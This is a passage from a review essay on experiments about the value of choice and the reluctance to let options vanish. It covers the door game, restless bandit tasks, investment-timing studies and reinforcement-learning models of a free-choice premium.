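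Pride in one's skill could matter more in the quiz, where a person who bets on her partner in effect admits that he is more likely to succeed. Choosing between two equally good lotteries gives her little to be proud of. The premium in the lottery experiment was 5%, lower than in the quiz or in Bartling's experiment. Freundt and colleagues think it is lower because their method removes other motives. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in stakes, tasks and participants, so the difference doesn't measure how much people pay for pride.

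The coin toss gives the best evidence that people dislike interference. When a coin would make the choice instead of another person, the average premium fell from 67 points to 33, and among the most consistent participants it was no longer reliably above zero. This suggests that part of the premium comes from wanting to keep another person out. But Bobadilla-Suarez's participants gave up much more to overrule an algorithm, so people can also want to keep control when no other person would take it.

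*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira et al., 2020) tested three motives separately in France and Japan: independence from others, power over others, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a measurable effect in either country. This fits the algorithm results better than it fits the coin-toss result, since a self-reliant person should object to anything that decides for her. The coin-toss result and this one could both be right if independence matters more for simple personal choices than for decision rights that affect other people.

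People who pay to delegate are unlikely to be doing it mainly to shift blame, since 31% would still have paid to use a coin. The exception would be if they were content to blame bad luck. Some people may like to leave close decisions to chance. In an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, which Freundt and colleagues cite, 29% paid to let a random device decide. Freundt's participants who had wavered somewhat between the lotteries in the first step were also more likely to pay to delegate than the most consistent ones (34% against 22%).

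Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the preference in general population samples from nine countries. The preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. Within countries, people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference for choosing, in line with the French and Japanese results. Differences between countries were correlated with attitudes to hierarchy but not with measures of individualism, although nine countries are too few to establish either pattern.

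## 2004: people pay to stop options from disappearing

A single $5 fee kept the Hawaii offer open, but a student torn between programming and poetry has to keep working at both for as long as he wants both options. Shin and Ariely turned his problem into a computer game, the door game, and ran four experiments with 439 people they recruited on campus. They wanted to know whether people spend more on an option when it might disappear and, if so, whether they do this because they like flexibility or because they dislike losing things.

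### The rules and the cost of upkeep

The screen shows a red, a blue and a green door, and the player has a fixed number of clicks, usually 100.

1. A click on a door opens the room behind it but earns nothing.
2. Each click inside the room pays a small random sum, on average 3 cents in the first experiment.
3. To change rooms, the player clicks on another door, which again earns nothing.
4. When the clicks run out, the player receives the total.

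Some players had permanent doors. For the others, every click shrank the doors of the two rooms they were not using by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door that a player ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good.

These rules let us calculate how many clicks a player loses by keeping all three doors available. A player who prefers the red room can click there 12 times, then click on the blue door, the green door and the red door, and start again. Three clicks in every 15 then earn nothing. A player with no favourite can lose only three in every 21 by spending 7 clicks on each room in turn, including the click that opens the door. Each door then goes 14 clicks without attention, one short of vanishing.

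| Way of playing 100 clicks at 3 cents | Clicks spent on doors | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 1 | $2.97 |
| Rotate through all three rooms | about 14 | about $2.58 |
| Live in one room and keep the others open | about 20 | about $2.40 |

In the first three experiments, all three rooms paid the same on average. One room's payments clustered tightly around the average, another's varied more, and the third occasionally paid a lot. A player who knew the averages were equal and cared only about money would stay in the first room she entered, because access to the other two had no option value.

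### More switching when doors can vanish

Shin and Ariely first gave the game to 157 people, who were told to make as much money as they could but not what the rooms paid. People with permanent doors switched rooms an average of 7.47 times, compared with 16.70 times for people with vanishing doors. The higher average is about enough switches to keep all three doors open for most of the game, although it could include both people who kept every door and people who kept only one.

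People with permanent doors earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room, and people with vanishing doors earned 14% less. The gap is 6 percentage points, but nine extra switches at 3 cents each come to about 9% of the possible earnings, so the group with vanishing doors may have been luckier with its random payments.

The two groups also switched at different times. With permanent doors, people switched most during the first ten clicks, when they knew least about the rooms. With vanishing doors, they switched most during the second ten, when a neglected door first came close to disappearing. Switching declined after that in both groups, but in the last ten clicks, when little time was left to use anything they might learn, people with vanishing doors still switched an average of 1.27 times, compared with 0.75 for people with permanent doors.

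These losses alone don't show that players overpaid, because players had to visit the rooms to learn what each one paid. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) note in *When to Walk Away* that players could not have known that the averages were equal. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) add in *Foraging for Alternatives* that three separate doors suggest a real choice, so players who expected the rooms to differ faced a hard search among nearly identical payments. Both teams replicated the extra switching in their own versions of the game.

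Learning about the rooms also takes more switches when doors can vanish. If a player needs 15 clicks in each room to judge it, permanent doors let her finish one room before moving to the next, with two switches in all. With vanishing doors, she has to return to each room before its door disappears, and Shin and Ariely put the minimum at six switches. A sensible player who knew nothing about the rooms would therefore switch more when doors could vanish, so the first experiment can't show whether players switched to learn about the rooms or because they hated to lose a door.

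### Practice, descriptions and pecking

The second experiment, with 105 people, varied what players knew. The game was shorter, at 50 clicks, but each room paid 6 cents on average, so players could still earn about $3. Some players got no information. Others first played a full practice game without pay, using the same rooms. A third group learned that all three rooms had the same average and saw graphs of how each room's payments varied, but weren't told which graph belonged to which door.

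Players with either kind of information switched less than players with none. But players with vanishing doors still switched more than players with permanent ones, and Shin and Ariely found no reliable evidence that information narrowed the gap. The experiment divided 105 people among six groups, so it could have missed a moderate narrowing.

The players who had read the description give the best evidence of overpayment in the four experiments. They knew that no room would earn them more than another, so the monetary option value was zero and each switch wasted 6 cents. They might still have looked for a room whose payments varied in a way they liked, such as one with occasional large sums, but once they had found it, they had no reason to keep the others open.

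To show that players were not just gathering information, Shin and Ariely counted "pecks", in which a player switches to another room, clicks there once and switches straight back. A peck takes three clicks and earns 6 cents, whereas three clicks in the original room would have earned 18. The player gives up 12 cents for one observation, when she could have stayed in the other room and made more observations at no further cost. People pecked an average of 0.36 times with vanishing doors and 0.07 times with permanent ones.

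The difference fits the idea that players visited rooms to save the doors. However, at most 36% of the people with vanishing doors pecked even once, and since each peck involves two switches, the extra pecking amounts to little more than half a switch per person. Pecking can also be sensible for someone still comparing the rooms, because it keeps open the chance to learn more later. It is wasteful only if the player already knows enough, and the researchers had to infer when players reached that point.

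Shin and Ariely looked at when players last visited the first room they abandoned. This was at about click 10 when doors were permanent and about click 27 when doors could vanish. They took the earlier figure as a sign of how soon people felt they could do without a room. But a player who leaves a permanent door at click 10 hasn't had to give anything up, since she can return whenever she likes, and she may simply never have got round to returning.

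### A fee for every switch

A lost click is easy to overlook because the player never sees the money it would have earned. In the third experiment, 86 people played 100 practice clicks and then 100 paid ones. For about half of them, each switch also cost 3 cents, and the screen displayed this charge in the same way as their earnings.

People switched doors an average of 13.26 times when unused doors vanished and 5.36 times when doors were permanent, across the conditions with and without the fee. Across both kinds of door, they averaged 10.8 switches without the fee and 6.65 with it. The fee did not clearly change the effect of vanishing doors, and Shin and Ariely concluded that people still want to keep options open when doing so has an explicit price.

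They also judged the fee's effect to be much smaller than that of the vanishing doors, but they compared two test statistics, 3.48 and 13.41, which grow with the square of a difference. The fee reduced switching by 4.15 switches and the vanishing doors increased it by 7.90, so the fee's effect was about half as large. The fee's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but if it is real, a 38% drop in switching in response to a 3-cent fee would mean that players cared quite a lot about the price.

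The cost of each switch is less certain. Shin and Ariely intended the 3-cent fee to match the average value of a click inside a room, and so double the cost of switching. But the average in their list of payments for this experiment is 10 cents. If the list is right, the fee raised the cost only from 10 cents to 13, and players gave up far more for each switch than in the earlier games.

### Doors that players could bring back

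People might switch to save the doors because they want the freedom to use them later, or just because they dislike watching them disappear. The fourth experiment was designed to separate these motives by letting some players bring back a door that had vanished. A small box appeared where the door had been, and a click on it restored the door and took the player into the room. Depending on the group, this cost nothing, 6 cents or 30 cents. The rooms now paid different amounts, averaging 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents, so that players had a reason to prefer one.

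When restoring a door is free, a player loses no freedom by letting it vanish, because entering the room takes one click either way. A player who wants only flexibility should therefore treat these doors as if they were permanent, while one who dislikes the disappearance itself should keep saving them.

The 91 players fell into five groups.

| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.06 |
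| Vanish for good | 12.76 |
| Vanish, free to restore | 10.38 |
| Vanish, 6 cents to restore | 13.00 |
| Vanish, 30 cents to restore | 12.12 |

Shin and Ariely found that players who could restore doors for free switched reliably more than players with permanent doors, and not reliably less than players whose doors vanished for good. The size of the restoration fee made no clear difference. They inferred that people were mainly avoiding loss, a tendency they called aversion to loss, or disappearance aversion. On this view, people don't particularly enjoy having three doors, but they feel some pain when they lose one.

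Shin and Ariely compare this reluctance to lose options to the endowment effect, in which people value an object more highly once they own it. A player who has been able to enter a room may come to feel that the option is hers, even though nobody in the game owns a door. "Aversion to option loss" is a more general term for being more reluctant to let an option disappear than its expected payoff justifies, whatever the feeling behind it.

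### How much the restored doors prove

The comparison between free restoration and permanent doors is the strongest part of the argument, because a player who cared only about money and access would treat the two games as identical. Players who could restore doors for free still made 4.32 more switches on average than players with permanent doors. At roughly 3 cents per switch, the extra switches cost them about 13 cents.

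The experiment was too small to support the other half of the inference, that flexibility hardly matters. Judging from the reported tests, the first two groups had about 16 or 17 people each, and the group with free restoration had about 25. Vanishing doors added 6.70 switches when the loss was permanent and 4.32 when players could restore the doors for free. Taken at face value, free restoration reduced the effect by about a third. With so few people, the true reduction could have been anywhere from zero to most of the effect, so some players may well have been protecting their flexibility.

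Shin and Ariely also treat the groups that paid 6 or 30 cents to restore a door as having their flexibility guaranteed. But a player who would have to pay 30 cents has a good reason to keep a door from vanishing. Visiting a spare room and coming straight back takes two clicks, worth about 6 cents, and keeps its door open for another 15 clicks. She could do this five times for the price of one restoration, so keeping the door open is cheaper if she is sure to want the room again within about 75 clicks. High switching in the 30-cent group is therefore compatible with either motive.

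The same players also had more to learn than those in the earlier experiments. Average payments in neighbouring rooms differed by half a cent per click, while a single payment typically differed from its room's average by more than a cent. After ten clicks in each of two neighbouring rooms, a player would have ranked them wrongly about one time in six. Someone who moved from the worst room to the best would recover the cost of the switch within about three clicks. Keeping the doors open for some time was therefore reasonable, unless restoring them was free.

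Players' insensitivity to the restoration fee is also weak evidence. The fee matters only to players who let a door vanish and then want it back, so those who kept saving their doors never had to pay it, whatever their motive. Players who could restore doors for free switched least of the three groups, as a liking for flexibility would predict. But those who faced a 30-cent fee switched slightly less than those who faced a 6-cent fee, which a liking for flexibility would not predict.

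Shin and Ariely found further support for a feeling of loss in their second experiment, where players were four times as likely to give up the less visited room first. The researchers reasoned that a player seeking information should abandon the room she knows best, while a player who has grown attached to a room should keep it. But people also click more in rooms where they have earned well. A player who got poor payments on her first few visits to a room would soon stop going there, so she would visit it less and give it up first even if she was attached to neither room.

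More surprisingly, practice in the same experiment widened the gap in how long players kept the room they eventually gave up first. The information they gained from practice should have made the spare rooms less useful. The researchers suggest that players who had lost doors in practice became keener not to lose them again. These players may also have carried over a habit of moving from room to room.

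### Loss or a prompt

Seeing a door shrink may remind players of a room they had forgotten while absorbed in another. These reminders would produce extra switching even if restoring doors was free and players felt nothing when one disappeared.

Shin and Ariely considered this possibility. In a footnote, they report a separate experiment in which they varied how visually striking the disappearance was and found no observable effect on players' actions. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but they give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large an effect they could have missed. Changing the display also would not remove every prompt. Players with vanishing doors received instructions about how doors shrink, recover and disappear, and some may have concluded that saving doors was part of playing well. Players who could restore doors saw the box only after a door had vanished,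 so those who never let one vanish never experienced how easily it came back.

A threat may also make people search more widely without making them value what is threatened. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) found that most people explored more when facing possible losses than possible gains, even if exploring was costly. The losses in that study were bad payoffs rather than vanishing options, but players who saw a door shrinking may have become more watchful in the same way.

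The paper offered its fourth experiment as initial evidence for the loss explanation, but Ariely has since stated that explanation more firmly. In *The Advantages of Closing a Few Doors*, a 2008 New York Times article, he says that "closing a door on an option is experienced as a loss" and that people will pay to avoid the emotion. The researchers inferred this emotion from the clicks and earnings they recorded in the experiments.

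A version in which neglected doors shrank to a sliver but never vanished would give players the same visual reminder without any loss. If they still switched about ten times, the reminder would be enough to explain the results with free restoration. If they switched about six times, as they did with permanent doors, the disappearance itself would be the more likely cause.

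## 2009–2018: is keeping options alive a bias or a sensible hedge?

The rooms in the door game paid nearly the same on average, and those averages never changed, so a spare room was worth little or nothing. But some jobs, customers and suppliers are much better than others, and a good one can turn bad, so an alternative is useful. Later experimenters built these features into the game to test whether people would keep only the options worth keeping.

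### Dropping the bad doors

In 2009 Ejova and colleagues gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. For half of them, every room gave an average of 3 points a click. For the others, three rooms gave 1 point, three gave 3 and three gave 5. Some players in each half had permanent doors, and the rest had doors that vanished if ignored for 15 clicks, as in Shin and Ariely's game. Players did not know how many points the rooms gave or whether the amounts differed.

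Keeping all nine doors open takes nine clicks in every 15, which leaves only six that earn anything. Ejova and colleagues expected this to make people give up some doors. But when the rooms were equal, players with vanishing doors still had four to six left at the end. In the last ten clicks, when a saved door could be of little further use, they also switched about four times, roughly twice as often as the other groups. When the rooms differed, players kept only one to three doors, and most of those they gave up were bad ones.

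Ejova and colleagues conclude that people hold on to options mainly when they can't tell which are better. Exploration can explain much of the switching among equal rooms, but hardly the four switches at the very end. Even in the unequal game, a player who had found one 5-point room didn't need two more like it, and would lose three of every 15 clicks by keeping all three available.

Each group had only eight people, and players within a group behaved very differently. When the doors were equal and permanent, six players each soon settled in one room, while two kept moving for most of the game. In a group this small and varied, one unusual player can noticeably shift the average.

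### Machines that wear out or improve

Neth and colleagues asked whether people keep more options when they expect to need them. They sent 63 students through three imaginary casinos, each with three slot machines in separate rooms and 100 clicks to spend. The students heard rumours that one casino's machines paid less the longer someone stayed, another's paid more, and the third's were steady. The machines worked the same way in all three casinos, so only the students' expectations differed. For some students, a room closed after 15 clicks without a visit.

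In the steady casino, students switched rooms an average of 8.9 times when rooms could close and 5.5 times when they could not. They switched more when they expected machines to wear out, and the threat of closure had a larger effect. They switched less when they expected machines to improve, but the threat still had some effect.

Most of this is sensible, because players need somewhere else to go when their machine is running down but not when it is improving. The instructions also said that machines would return to their starting level whenever a player changed rooms, so a short visit to a single spare room should have been enough to restore a worn machine.

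The 3.4 extra switches in the steady casino cost students just under 4% of their earnings, and students under threat were no better at learning which room paid most. But by the second or third quarter of the game, students in the steady and improving casinos had dropped to an average of at most two switches per 25 clicks, too few to keep all three rooms open.

Neth and colleagues argue that the apparent bias is an adaptation to a world where good options aren't guaranteed to stay good. The habit could well come from this, but that doesn't make the extra switches worthwhile in a casino where staying put was supposed to pay. Neth and colleagues acknowledge that the students may not have fully trusted the rumours, which were indeed false.

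Experience at work may strengthen the habit. Bonney, Plouffe and Brady (2016), in *Investigations of sales representatives’ valuation of options*, ran three studies modelled on the door game and found that salespeople valued vanishing options more than other people did, especially if their pay depended on performance. Salespeople may have learned to keep in touch with all their customers because neglected ones may go elsewhere, or the job may attract people who already tend to keep their options open. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, because performance pay should make people more careful.

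People normally switch less when switching costs more, as *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* found. The extra switching in door games is therefore unlikely to come from a general liking for switching.

### Payoffs that drift

In these games, a good option never went bad. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) reports two online experiments, with 400 and 300 people, in which good options could go bad. In a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, people choose repeatedly among options and learn their payoffs by trying them. The task is restless if the payoffs drift.

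The player sees six buttons and has 50 clicks. Every click on a button earns points, so, unlike in the door game, switching does not use up an extra click. At the start, two buttons give an average of 80 points per click, one gives 60, one gives 40 and two give 20. The points from a single click typically differ from the button's average by about 6.

Navarro and colleagues varied two things:

- **Drift:** the averages stayed fixed for some players. For others they moved at random after every click, typically by about 6 points (slow drift) or 12 points (fast drift).
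- **Disappearance:** half of the conditions had permanent buttons. In the others, a counter beside each button started at 15 and fell by one whenever the player clicked elsewhere. Clicking the button reset its counter, and at zero the button vanished for good.

Payoffs stayed between 1 and 99 in the first experiment. The second had no upper limit, so one button's payoff was often far higher than the others'. Each person played three games under the same conditions and received a flat $1.70, so wasted points did not cost them money.

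The table gives the percentage of the last five clicks that people spent on either of the two best buttons.

| Payoffs | First experiment, permanent | First experiment, vanishing | Second experiment, permanent | Second experiment, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96 | 82 | 93 | 82 |
| Slow drift | 68 | 54 | 75 | 60 |
| Fast drift | 50 | 41 | 70 | 53 |

People did worse with vanishing buttons every time, but this alone doesn't show that they wasted clicks on saving them. One of the two best buttons might already have vanished, so a player could no longer choose it. Someone who played exactly the same way in both versions could therefore score lower when buttons vanished. Navarro and colleagues simulated such a player to see how it would do.

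### The simulated player

The simulated player learns with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. For each button it stores an estimate E of the average payoff and a variance S, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. When a click pays r points, the estimate moves part of the way toward r:

new E = old E + K × (r − old E).

The fraction K depends on how uncertain the estimate is compared with how noisy the payments are:

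K = (S + d²) / (S + d² + n²),

where d is the typical drift per click and n is the typical scatter of payments, here 6 points. After the click, the variance falls to (1 − K)(S + d²). The estimates for the other five buttons stay where they are, but their variances grow by d², because their payoffs may have drifted unseen.

Every button starts with an estimate of 50 and a variance of 1,000. Suppose drift is slow and the first click on a button earns 80 points. Then K is 1,036/1,072, or about 0.97, so the estimate rises to 79 and the variance falls to about 35. If the simulated player then ignores the button for 14 clicks, the variance rises to about 540. The estimate is then typically off by about 23 points, the square root of the variance.

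The simulated player chooses a button by Thompson sampling: it draws a random value for each button from a bell curve with that button's estimate and variance, then clicks on the one with the highest draw. Buttons with high estimates usually win, but an uncertain one sometimes does. Suppose the player has spent the last 14 clicks on a button worth about 80, ignoring another that it estimates at 60. If payoffs drift slowly, the ignored button wins about one draw in five. If payoffs are fixed, uncertainty about that button does not grow, and it wins fewer than one draw in a thousand, even if the player has tried it only once.

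Navarro and colleagues set d and n to their true values instead of fitting them to people's choices. Even so, the simulation closely matched people's rate of good choices when buttons were permanent, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. When buttons could vanish, people switched more often and chose good buttons less often than the simulation did. They typically had three or four buttons left at the end, compared with one or two in the simulation.

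The comparison is also evidence against the simple explanation that people overestimate how much payoffs change. When payoffs drifted but buttons were permanent, people switched slightly less than the simulation did. They switched more than the simulation only when buttons could vanish, so any exaggerated fear of change would have to come from the threat of losing a button.

### What a careful planner would keep

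The simulation plays suboptimally. It does not use the counters or the number of clicks left, so it does nothing special to save a valuable button that is about to vanish, and it may try an uncertain button on the last click. A perfect planner would sometimes keep a button that the simulation loses. Navarro and colleagues do not present the simulation as a standard of rational play, although people rarely beat it. The two extra buttons that people kept therefore do not directly measure how much they overvalued keeping options open.

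A rough calculation helps show when a spare button is worth keeping. Suppose the best button yields 80 points per click, a rival yields 60, and 45 clicks remain. The player can keep the rival available by clicking it about once every 15 clicks. Each of these three visits loses the player 20 points, for a total of 60. If the rival later overtook the best button, having it available might gain the player 400 points, for instance 20 extra points on each of 20 clicks. The visits are then worthwhile only if the chance of this is greater than 60/400, or 15%.

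The next table repeats the calculation for worse buttons, with the same possible gain of 400 points. The last two columns give the chance that a button will be worth more than the 80-point button after 15 clicks of drift, ignoring the limits on payoffs. With fixed payoffs, this chance is zero.

| Spare button pays | Cost of three visits | Chance needed to break even | Chance of being ahead, slow drift | Chance of being ahead, fast drift |
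|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 15% | 27% | 38% |
| 40 | 120 | 30% | 11% | 27% |
| 20 | 180 | 45% | 3% | 18% |

The chance of overtaking rises later in the game, when the player has fewer clicks left to benefit from it. The second 80-point button is also already a backup, which makes any third button less valuable than calculated. Still, a careful player could reasonably keep about three buttons when payoffs drift, but she should settle for one once she knows the payoffs are fixed.

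By this standard, people kept roughly a sensible number of buttons when payoffs drifted and too many when payoffs were fixed. They hardly adjusted the number to the amount of drift. In the first experiment, the average number of available buttons over the whole game was 4.6 with fixed payoffs, 4.9 with slow drift and 5.2 with fast drift. These averages are high partly because no button could vanish before the fifteenth click. In the second experiment, the averages were 4.7, 4.8 and 4.6. The lack of an increase there is less surprising, because fast drift often left one button far ahead of the others, which made spare buttons less useful. People may also have found it hard to tell within 50 clicks how fast the payoffs were changing.

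People also timed their visits inefficiently. The most efficient way to keep a button is to wait until its counter has almost run out, because returning earlier takes more visits for the same protection. Compared with the simulation, people became steadily more likely to choose a button as its counter fell, even from 15 to 11, which still left enough time to visit every other button twice. Navarro and colleagues note that people treated the counter as a growing danger, although it was a known deadline. However, the smooth rise is an average over many players, so it could also come from individuals who each waited for a different number.

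Practice helped somewhat. About 70% of people scored higher in their third game than in their first, and they kept fewer buttons, though still more than the simulation did.

Navarro and colleagues suggest that the remaining excess could be a reasonable response to limited planning. Few people can work out in their heads whether to save a button, because they would have to estimate the drift, the chance of overtaking and the gain over the remaining clicks. People who know this limit might keep a few more options than they can see a use for. In the game with fixed payoffs, saving the 60-point and 40-point buttons to the end takes about two visits each and loses 120 points, or 3% of the 4,000 available. That loss is small, and the same rule could prevent much larger losses when conditions change.

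Almost any amount of hoarding could count as insurance against bad planning, so the explanation would be more convincing if people hoarded less once planning became easy. But Shin and Ariely's players kept saving doors even when they knew that all three rooms paid the same on average, which left them almost nothing to plan. They may have been following a rule that serves them well elsewhere.

### Monkeys and a shrinking icon

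Perdue and Brown (2018) tried a simpler version with capuchin monkeys and people. As Englund and Cronin describe it, the monkeys chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same overall rate of reward. The icon they did not pick shrank and would eventually disappear unless they picked it, which restored it to full size. As a group, the capuchins sometimes returned to the icon they liked less as it shrank. People did so too, but individuals varied widely.

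Englund and Cronin take this as evidence that having a choice is worth more than the options themselves. But the experiment doesn't show how much food a monkey would give up to keep a choice, because a monkey that rescued the other icon lost no food on average, only its preferred level of risk. The shrinking may also have drawn the monkeys' attention to the icon.

The result is also useful because capuchins read no instructions. They can't have gone back because they thought they were supposed to, as some players of the door game might have.

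### Giving up the option to wait

In laboratory experiments, people have tended to make irreversible investments too early, at least at first. If they generally overvalued options, we would expect them to wait too long instead.

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) showed people an investment whose value V moved up and down at random. At any moment a participant could pay a fixed cost C to receive V, which earned her V − C and ended the opportunity. If she waited, V might rise, but the opportunity could expire without warning and leave her with nothing.

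The best rule is to invest when the value V first reaches (1 + w) × C, where C is the cost and w is the premium for giving up the option to wait. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, give the formula w = 1/(β − 1). The premium is larger when the value swings more widely or the opportunity is less likely to expire, because both make β smaller. In their experiment, V changed by 3% five times a second. In one condition, the opportunity lasted about 29 seconds on average and β was 3, so w was 0.5 and an investor with a cost of 60 should have waited for a value of 90. In the other, it lasted about 67 seconds and β was 2.25, so w was 0.8 and the same investor should have waited for 108.

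Investing slightly too early does little harm. The average profit from investing at a target value V is proportional to (V − C)/V^β, where C is the cost. A higher target brings more profit if the investor reaches it, but the opportunity is more likely to expire first. With a cost of 60 and β at 2.25, the most profitable target is 108. Lowering the target to 84 reduces the average profit by 12%, while lowering it to 72 reduces the profit by 38%.

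In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, an earlier version of *Learning to wait*, 69 people each played 80 rounds in which they chose when to invest. When the optimal premium was low, they invested at close to the optimal value. When it was medium or high, they invested too early on average, but came close to the optimal value by the last 20 rounds. They responded too weakly to differences in volatility and in the risk of expiry. They reliably adjusted after losing profit by investing early. Their reactions to missing an opportunity were stronger on average, but varied more from person to person.

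People did give up waiting when it made sense, such as when a rival could take the opportunity first. In some rounds of the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, three investors competed and the first to invest took everything. They invested at much lower values than when they were alone, as the theory predicted.

These results seem to contradict the door games, since people paid too much to keep doors and buttons but accepted too little in return for the option to wait. Both could happen if people respond too little to differences in what options are worth. Someone who puts roughly the same moderate value on every option will pay too much for worthless ones and too little for valuable ones. This would explain why Navarro's players kept similar numbers of buttons whether or not payoffs drifted, and why Oprea's investors responded too weakly to volatility.

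Another possibility is that people in both tasks were trying to keep something from disappearing. In the investment task, the profit on the screen could disappear, and investing secured it but gave up the option to wait. The strong average reaction to missed opportunities fits this explanation, but the investment experiment was not designed to test it.

### When people hold on too long, and when they don't

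Later experiments provide some support for both explanations. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people choose between options immediately or wait for more information. People acquired too much information when it was costly and too little when it was cheap, and these mistakes cost them between 10% and 25% of their potential payoffs. Responding too weakly to the price explains both mistakes, while a general liking for delay would explain only the excess.

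People can also guard too heavily against a permanent loss. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had people decide how much cash to hold back in order to survive. When survival and profit conflicted sharply, they kept too much cash and earned less than they could have. Changes to the feedback, parameters and framing did not eliminate this. Ordinary caution about risk can't explain it either, because Oprea shows in a supplement that hoarding cash made earnings more variable than the most profitable policy would have. These participants seem to have valued survival for its own sake, much as some of the door game's players seemed to value keeping a door.

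*When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, by Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on a related problem. Each of 3,632 people had 100 presses to use on buttons that gave either 1 point or nothing. Each button had its own unknown chance of giving a point. Participants could switch to a new button at any time without penalty, but could never go back to an old one.

The researchers worked out the best policy exactly:

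- A person should stay with a button that has never failed.
- She should leave as soon as its failures equal or outnumber its successes.
- In between, it depends on how many presses remain. After three successes and one failure, she should leave only if at least 39 presses are left, because only then does she have enough time to benefit from finding something better.

People followed the general pattern and tried about as many buttons as the best policy would, but they were slow to leave bad ones. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, they still kept it about half the time. For example, if a button had succeeded once and failed three times, the best estimate of its chance of success was one in three, against one in two for a new button, since participants knew that all chances of success were equally likely. They usually left before failures outnumbered successes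 by five.

A bad button was the only one participants could use, so those who held on to it were not keeping a spare. They may have been reluctant to lose it for good, but they may also have been too optimistic about it or unwilling to waste the presses they had already made. Participants also responded too weakly to the number of presses left. With middling buttons, they were slightly more likely to leave when few presses remained, although they should have been less likely to.

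People do better in some tasks where keeping an option has an explicit price. In *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option* (Marcu and Noussair, 2022), people searched through a series of offers, and in some conditions they could pay to freeze an offer while they kept looking. When the cost of freezing or the length of the search changed, people's behavior changed in the ways a model of optimal search predicts. Adding regret, risk aversion, attention to sunk costs or miscounting of the remaining periods did not improve the model's predictions. A visible price does not always stop people from overpaying to keep options, since Shin and Ariely's players still saved their doors when the screen showed a charge for every switch. However, a frozen offer has a known value and the person decides once whether to pay for it, while a player in the door game has to guess what a room may be worth later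 and decide again every few clicks as its door visibly shrinks.

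## From 2011: how a taste for choosing could be learned

A shopper who insists on picking her own apples, even when they are all alike, has come to value choosing almost for its own sake. People sometimes come to value money in the same way and keep saving more than they could ever spend. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for the process that turns a means into an end, both in the brain and in simple equations that describe how people and animals learn from rewards.

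### A cue that announces a choice

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, recorded people's brain activity while showing them cues that signaled whether they were about to make a choice. People liked the choice cues more than the no-choice cues, although both led to the same amounts of money. While people waited to choose, activity rose in several regions involved in motivation, most clearly in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that also responds when people expect a reward.

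In a later review, *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) take such findings as support for the idea that an opportunity to choose has a value of its own. But the striatum would respond the same way if people had learned to expect good things after a choice. It also responds to money, which people learn to value. People may also be more alert when they are about to choose than when they are about to follow an instruction. The activity therefore supports people's reports that they liked the cues, but can't show why they liked them.

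Experiments with rodents found a similar result for punishments. Ly and colleagues report that dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards, rose in part of the striatum when the animals could escape electric shocks. Long exposure to shocks they could not control lowered it. The dopamine system seems to respond to control even when there is nothing pleasant to choose, but these animals had a practical reason to care about control because it let them escape the shocks.

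### Value that rubs off

The simplest explanation is that choice gains value from the rewards that follow it. Psychologists use the term conditioned reinforcement for this process, which also makes a hungry rat work for the click of a food dispenser. A standard equation for it is

new V(cue) = V(cue) + α × [r + V(next) − V(cue)].

Here V(cue) is the value a learner gives to a cue, r is any immediate reward, and V(next) is the value of whatever follows. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things turned out than the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the learner moves V(cue) toward the new evidence.

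Suppose a person's choices in everyday life have earned her 0.75 of a reward on average, and imposed options 0.5. In an experiment, both yield 0.5. She starts with a preference of 0.25 for choosing, but with a learning rate of 0.1 she loses a tenth of what remains on every trial. Her preference falls to 0.09 after 10 trials and 0.03 after 20. By this account, a taste for choice should fade once choosing no longer brings larger rewards.

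A taste for choosing need not fade quickly, though. A person who has made many thousands of useful choices may learn about choices in general much more slowly than about the pictures on a screen, so an hour in a laboratory would hardly change her preference.

### Extra credit for one's own choices

A second possibility is that people learn too much from their own successes. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, tested this with a game in which people learned how much different Japanese characters were worth. According to Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, 80 people played. Each character had fixed odds of winning or losing a point, and the best won 80% of the time and the worst 20%.

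Players chose freely among six of the characters. On other trials, mixed in with these, the computer told them which of six different characters to take. The computer copied each player's free choices, so every freely chosen character had a match that the player had met equally often on instructed trials. When players later chose between the two characters in a matched pair, they preferred the one they had picked freely. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, praise this design because it avoids the common problem that a person who picks one of two similar items may already have liked it slightly more.

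Cockburn and colleagues explain the preference by supposing that a free choice enlarges the prediction error when the news is good. In simplified form,

new Q = Q + α × k × (r − Q) after a free choice that turns out better than expected,

new Q = Q + α × (r − Q) in all other cases,

where Q is the value of the character and k is greater than 1. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let k be 2. An instructed character that wins 80% of the time settles around 0.80, its true value. Its freely chosen twin settles where the enlarged rises balance the ordinary falls, at 0.8 × 2 × (1 − Q) = 0.2 × Q, which gives a Q of about 0.89. The equation for cues can then pass this inflated value back to anything that announces a free choice.

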